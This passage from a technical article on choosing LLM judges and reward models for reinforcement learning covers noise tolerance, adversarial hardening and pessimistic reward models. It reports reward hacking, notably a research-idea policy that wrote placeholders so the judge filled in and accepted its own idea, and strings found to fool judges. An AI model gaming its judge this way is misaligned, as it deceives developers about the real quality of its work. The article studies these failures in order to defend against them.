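A worst-case criterion also ignores how much ordinary noise a judge adds. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right. A right response then earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The gap between them is

$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$$

which is Youden's index from the fourth section. Gupta and Joshi explain that subtracting the group average leaves the clean training signal multiplied by $J$, although dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. Judges that accept everything and judges that reject everything both have $J=0$.

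If the judge's errors are random each time it sees a response, right responses earn more on average whenever $J$ is positive, and no wrong response reliably earns a reward. Long training can still approach the result of training on a perfect judge. If the judge accepts the same wrong responses every time, those responses earn as much as right ones, and the policy can learn to keep producing them. Egashira and colleagues' "python" checker had a $J$ close to 1 before training and still led to a collapse.

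A KL penalty makes random errors more harmful. The ideal policy under the penalty multiplies the base policy's odds of a right response by $e^{J/\beta}$. With β = 0.25 and a base policy that is right 40% of the time, a perfect judge ($J=1$) leads to 97% right responses, and a judge with $J=0.3$ leads to only 69%.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured this tolerance in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using simple programming problems with three tests each. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in groups of 16 responses. With probability $p$, they inverted every test result in a group, redrawing the noise each time a prompt came up. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 held-out problems at each run's best checkpoint.

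| Share of groups inverted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.880 | 0.817 | 0.599 |

The untrained policy scored 0.487. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so inverting each group with probability $p$ multiplies the expected signal by $1-2p$. At 30% noise, 40% of the signal is left, which was enough for the policy to improve. At 50%, the expected signal from the tests is zero. The policy still improved, probably because the researchers left intact a fixed penalty for answers without a code block.

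Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold. At 20% noise, their 95% interval for the change in score at two fixed late checkpoints runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The kind of noise also matters. Inverting the rewards of 10% of individual responses, instead of whole groups, lowered the best score to 0.864 (two runs). One likely reason is that a single inverted reward in a group of wrong responses gives that response a very large advantage, whereas inverting a whole group of equal rewards changes nothing.

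They then varied the two error rates separately, with one run per combination:

| False-negative rate | FPR 5% | FPR 15% | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

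The scores fall towards the bottom-right corner of the grid, where $J$ approaches zero, but the grid can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Each false-negative event made the judge reject the whole group, and each false-positive event made it accept the whole group. Either event alone sets all the advantages to zero, and both together reverse them. Swapping the two rates therefore gives the policy the same distribution of signals, apart from the penalty for missing code. The scores for the two ways of assigning the 5% and 50% rates, 0.896 and 0.878, differ only because of chance or that penalty.

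Tolerance of reward noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, although $J$ was 0.4. They also cite a programming study by Rad and colleagues that compared judges with the same $J$ of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward.

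Errors by language-model judges do more harm, because they depend on the response. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct responses, so they were similarly good at recognizing correct work. The experiment included only one run per judge and doesn't isolate which errors caused the difference.

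Gupta and Joshi found conflicting advice on whether developers should maximize $J$ or precision. The choice depends on whether the policy can repeat the judge's errors. $J$ measures the signal when errors are random. Precision matters more when the judge accepts the same wrong responses each time, because it sets the limit that the ideal policy approaches under strong optimization.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

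Research on image classifiers suggests that making a judge more reliable on unusual responses could make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy trade off in a simple setting, and argued that robust classifiers learn different features from standard ones.

Suppose a classifier can use one strong cue and many weak ones. The strong cue gives the right label 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot change it. Each weak cue is only slightly related to the label, but a classifier that combines them can reach 99% accuracy. If an attacker can slightly change each weak cue so that it looks as it would under the opposite label, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong cue gets 95% with or without the attack.

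A judge might use weak cues such as length, a confident tone or tidy formatting. These cues correlate with correctness in ordinary responses, but a policy can learn to produce them without solving the problem. A judge that ignores them would lose some average accuracy. There is similar evidence from image classifiers. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites a comparison of 18 classifier designs in which the more accurate ones were more vulnerable to attack.

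Experiments with hardened judges showed a much smaller loss of accuracy. Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacking policy and added its successful attacks to a reward model's training data, as described in the sixth section. The hardened model scored 83.99% on RewardBench and the ordinary one 83.29%. The hardened model gained 2.9 points on hard chat prompts and lost 1.1 on easier ones. However, the researchers chose which checkpoints to keep by their RewardBench scores, so the comparison may miss a loss of accuracy on other data.

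Pathmanathan and Huang searched for failures with judge-guided decoding and reported a small loss of accuracy, from 63.28% to 62.69% on one preference dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. With 512 test pairs each, the standard error of a single figure is about 2 points, so either drop could be due to chance. The hardened judge held up better on average when the researchers padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but not when they capitalized them.

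Hardening the judge mostly made training more stable. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests with a gold reward model, it only slightly raised the best quality that any policy reached, and mainly delayed the decline. Training the judge on more than about 1,000 attacks made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were similar and the judge overfitted to them. Two rounds of attack and retraining took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training of a judge and a policy. Policies trained on Pathmanathan and Huang's hardened judge were about as fluent as before and equally or slightly less harmful.

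Hardening a judge by training it to reject strings that have fooled it also leaves it vulnerable to other strings. Gupta and Joshi report that when Li and colleagues did this, the average number of false positives in a GRPO run fell from 655 to 42, and hardening prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it. A new search against the hardened judges still found strings that they accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

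The loss of accuracy on other responses may be small because most of these attacks look nothing like ordinary responses, so a judge can learn to reject them without giving up the cues it uses elsewhere. Learning to reject fluent wrong answers should reduce accuracy more, because they share weak cues with right answers, but these hardening experiments barely test that case.

### Ways to combine the measures

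A developer has to combine some measure of ordinary usefulness with a worst-case measure. Consider four invented judges:

| Judge | False negatives | False positives | $J$ | Accuracy if 10% are right | False positives on the worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (rejects everything) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| L | 40% | 2% | 0.58 | 94% | 5% |
| M | 10% | 8% | 0.82 | 92% | 30% |
| N | 5% | 6% | 0.89 | 94% | 90% |

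One rule sets a minimum for ordinary performance and ranks the remaining judges by their worst category. The judge it selects depends on the minimum. If the minimum is 90% accuracy, all four judges pass and the rule selects K. If it is a $J$ of 0.5, K fails and the rule selects L, and at 0.7 it selects M. $J$ works better than accuracy here because it doesn't depend on the share of right responses. For judges that give graded scores, the developer would also need a minimum reward variance on the base policy's responses.

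There is little evidence on where to set the minimum. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those figures depend on the prompts and the kinds of error, so a developer would have to recalibrate them.

A weighted score avoids a sharp cutoff. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into its ordinary error and a *boundary error*, on examples it gets right until an attacker changes them slightly. The paper's training method trades one off against the other. The same split would work for judges. If a judge misgrades 5% of responses, and the policy could rewrite another 20% to reverse a correct verdict, the judge's error under attack is 25%.

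In the table, the developer could add $J$ to the share of wrong responses that the judge rejects in its worst category. With equal weights, L scores 0.765 and M 0.760, so the choice between them depends on a difference too small to measure. If $J$ gets more than about 90% of the weight, N scores highest despite accepting 90% of one kind of wrong response. If $J$ gets less than about 8%, K scores highest. A minimum prevents a good result on one measure from hiding a very bad one on the other. Razin and colleagues did find that the average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain in gold score better than either alone, with a Pearson correlation of 0.94, but neither is a worst-case measure.

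The third approach changes the judge itself. A *pessimistic* reward model gives low scores to responses whose quality its training data leave uncertain. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tuned a reward model $r$ to minimize

$$\big(V_r(\pi_{n,r})-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

Here $\pi_{n,r}$ is best-of-n sampling using $r$ to pick the best response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, $V_r$ is a policy's average score under $r$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss on human preference pairs. At each step, the algorithm draws 64 responses, finds the one the current reward model scores highest, and adjusts the model to lower that response's score relative to the reference policy's while still predicting the preferences.

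The second term discourages the reward model from giving every response the same score. A constant score makes the first term zero, but it also assigns 50% probability to each preference, for a loss of log 2 per pair. If β were too small, the reward model would be too cautious and would underrate good policies along with bad ones.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summarization with one-billion-parameter models. A larger language model compared each policy's summaries with human ones.

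| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one | KL divergence without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one did not. But the two models' best results were almost the same, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without improving much on it. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic model did better, at 98.3% against 91.8% for an ordinary reward model with a penalty. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the true reward is among those the model can represent, and covers only best-of-n policies whose responses the preference data represent well. It doesn't extend to the large divergences in the table. A developer choosing among judges could fine-tune each candidate this way first,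 but would still have to compare the results.

### A judge chosen for precision

Salimi and colleagues faced this choice while training a 14-billion-parameter policy to propose research ideas. The judge received a research question, the abstract of a real paper that had answered it, and the policy's idea. It gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's method. With early judges, the policy learned to write a placeholder such as "... the answer part ...". The judge then filled in the missing idea while reasoning and accepted its own text as a match for the abstract.

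The researchers collected 177 ideas from several training runs as examples of what policies had learned to write. Seven experts labelled each idea, and the researchers used the labelled set to compare judges. They chose among them mainly by precision, reasoning that false positives drive reward hacking.

| Judge design | Precision | Share of right ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four-role debate without the analyst | 0.780 | – |
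| Single call to one model | 0.85 | – |
| Three analysts and an evaluator | 0.962 | 37.2% |
| Two analysts and an evaluator (chosen) | 1.00 | 30.0% |
| Four-role debate without the evaluator | 1.00 | 3.3% |

The designs in the first and last rows each leave out one role from a larger debate among a moderator, an analyst, a critic and an evaluator. Two designs in the table had perfect precision but differed in recall, the share of right ideas they accepted. In effect, the researchers ranked judges by precision and used recall to rule out the one that rejected almost everything.

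Choosing by $J$ would probably have selected a different judge. The chosen judge has no false positives, so its $J$ equals the share of right ideas it accepts, which is 0.30. The judge with three analysts would have a $J$ of about 0.36 if the set held equal numbers of right and wrong ideas. Precision is easier to defend here because the policy had already shown that it could find a false positive and repeat it.

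The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the experts had marked all 177 ideas as right, the chosen judge would have accepted only about 53. By the formula in the seventh section, 53 acceptances without an error are consistent with a true error rate of 5.5%. The researchers also tried more than 50 prompts and assessed each change on the same set, so some of the winning design's score may be luck. The hacked ideas came from policies trained against earlier judges, so they may not include the errors that a policy would find in the final judge.

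In a blind test on 30 open research questions, experts rated the trained policy's ideas higher than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), and slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). Some of the gain may come from selection, since the trained policy wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel. Salimi and colleagues compared the judge designs only by precision and recall, without training a policy on each, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the judge with three analysts would have produced a better policy or one that exploited the judge.
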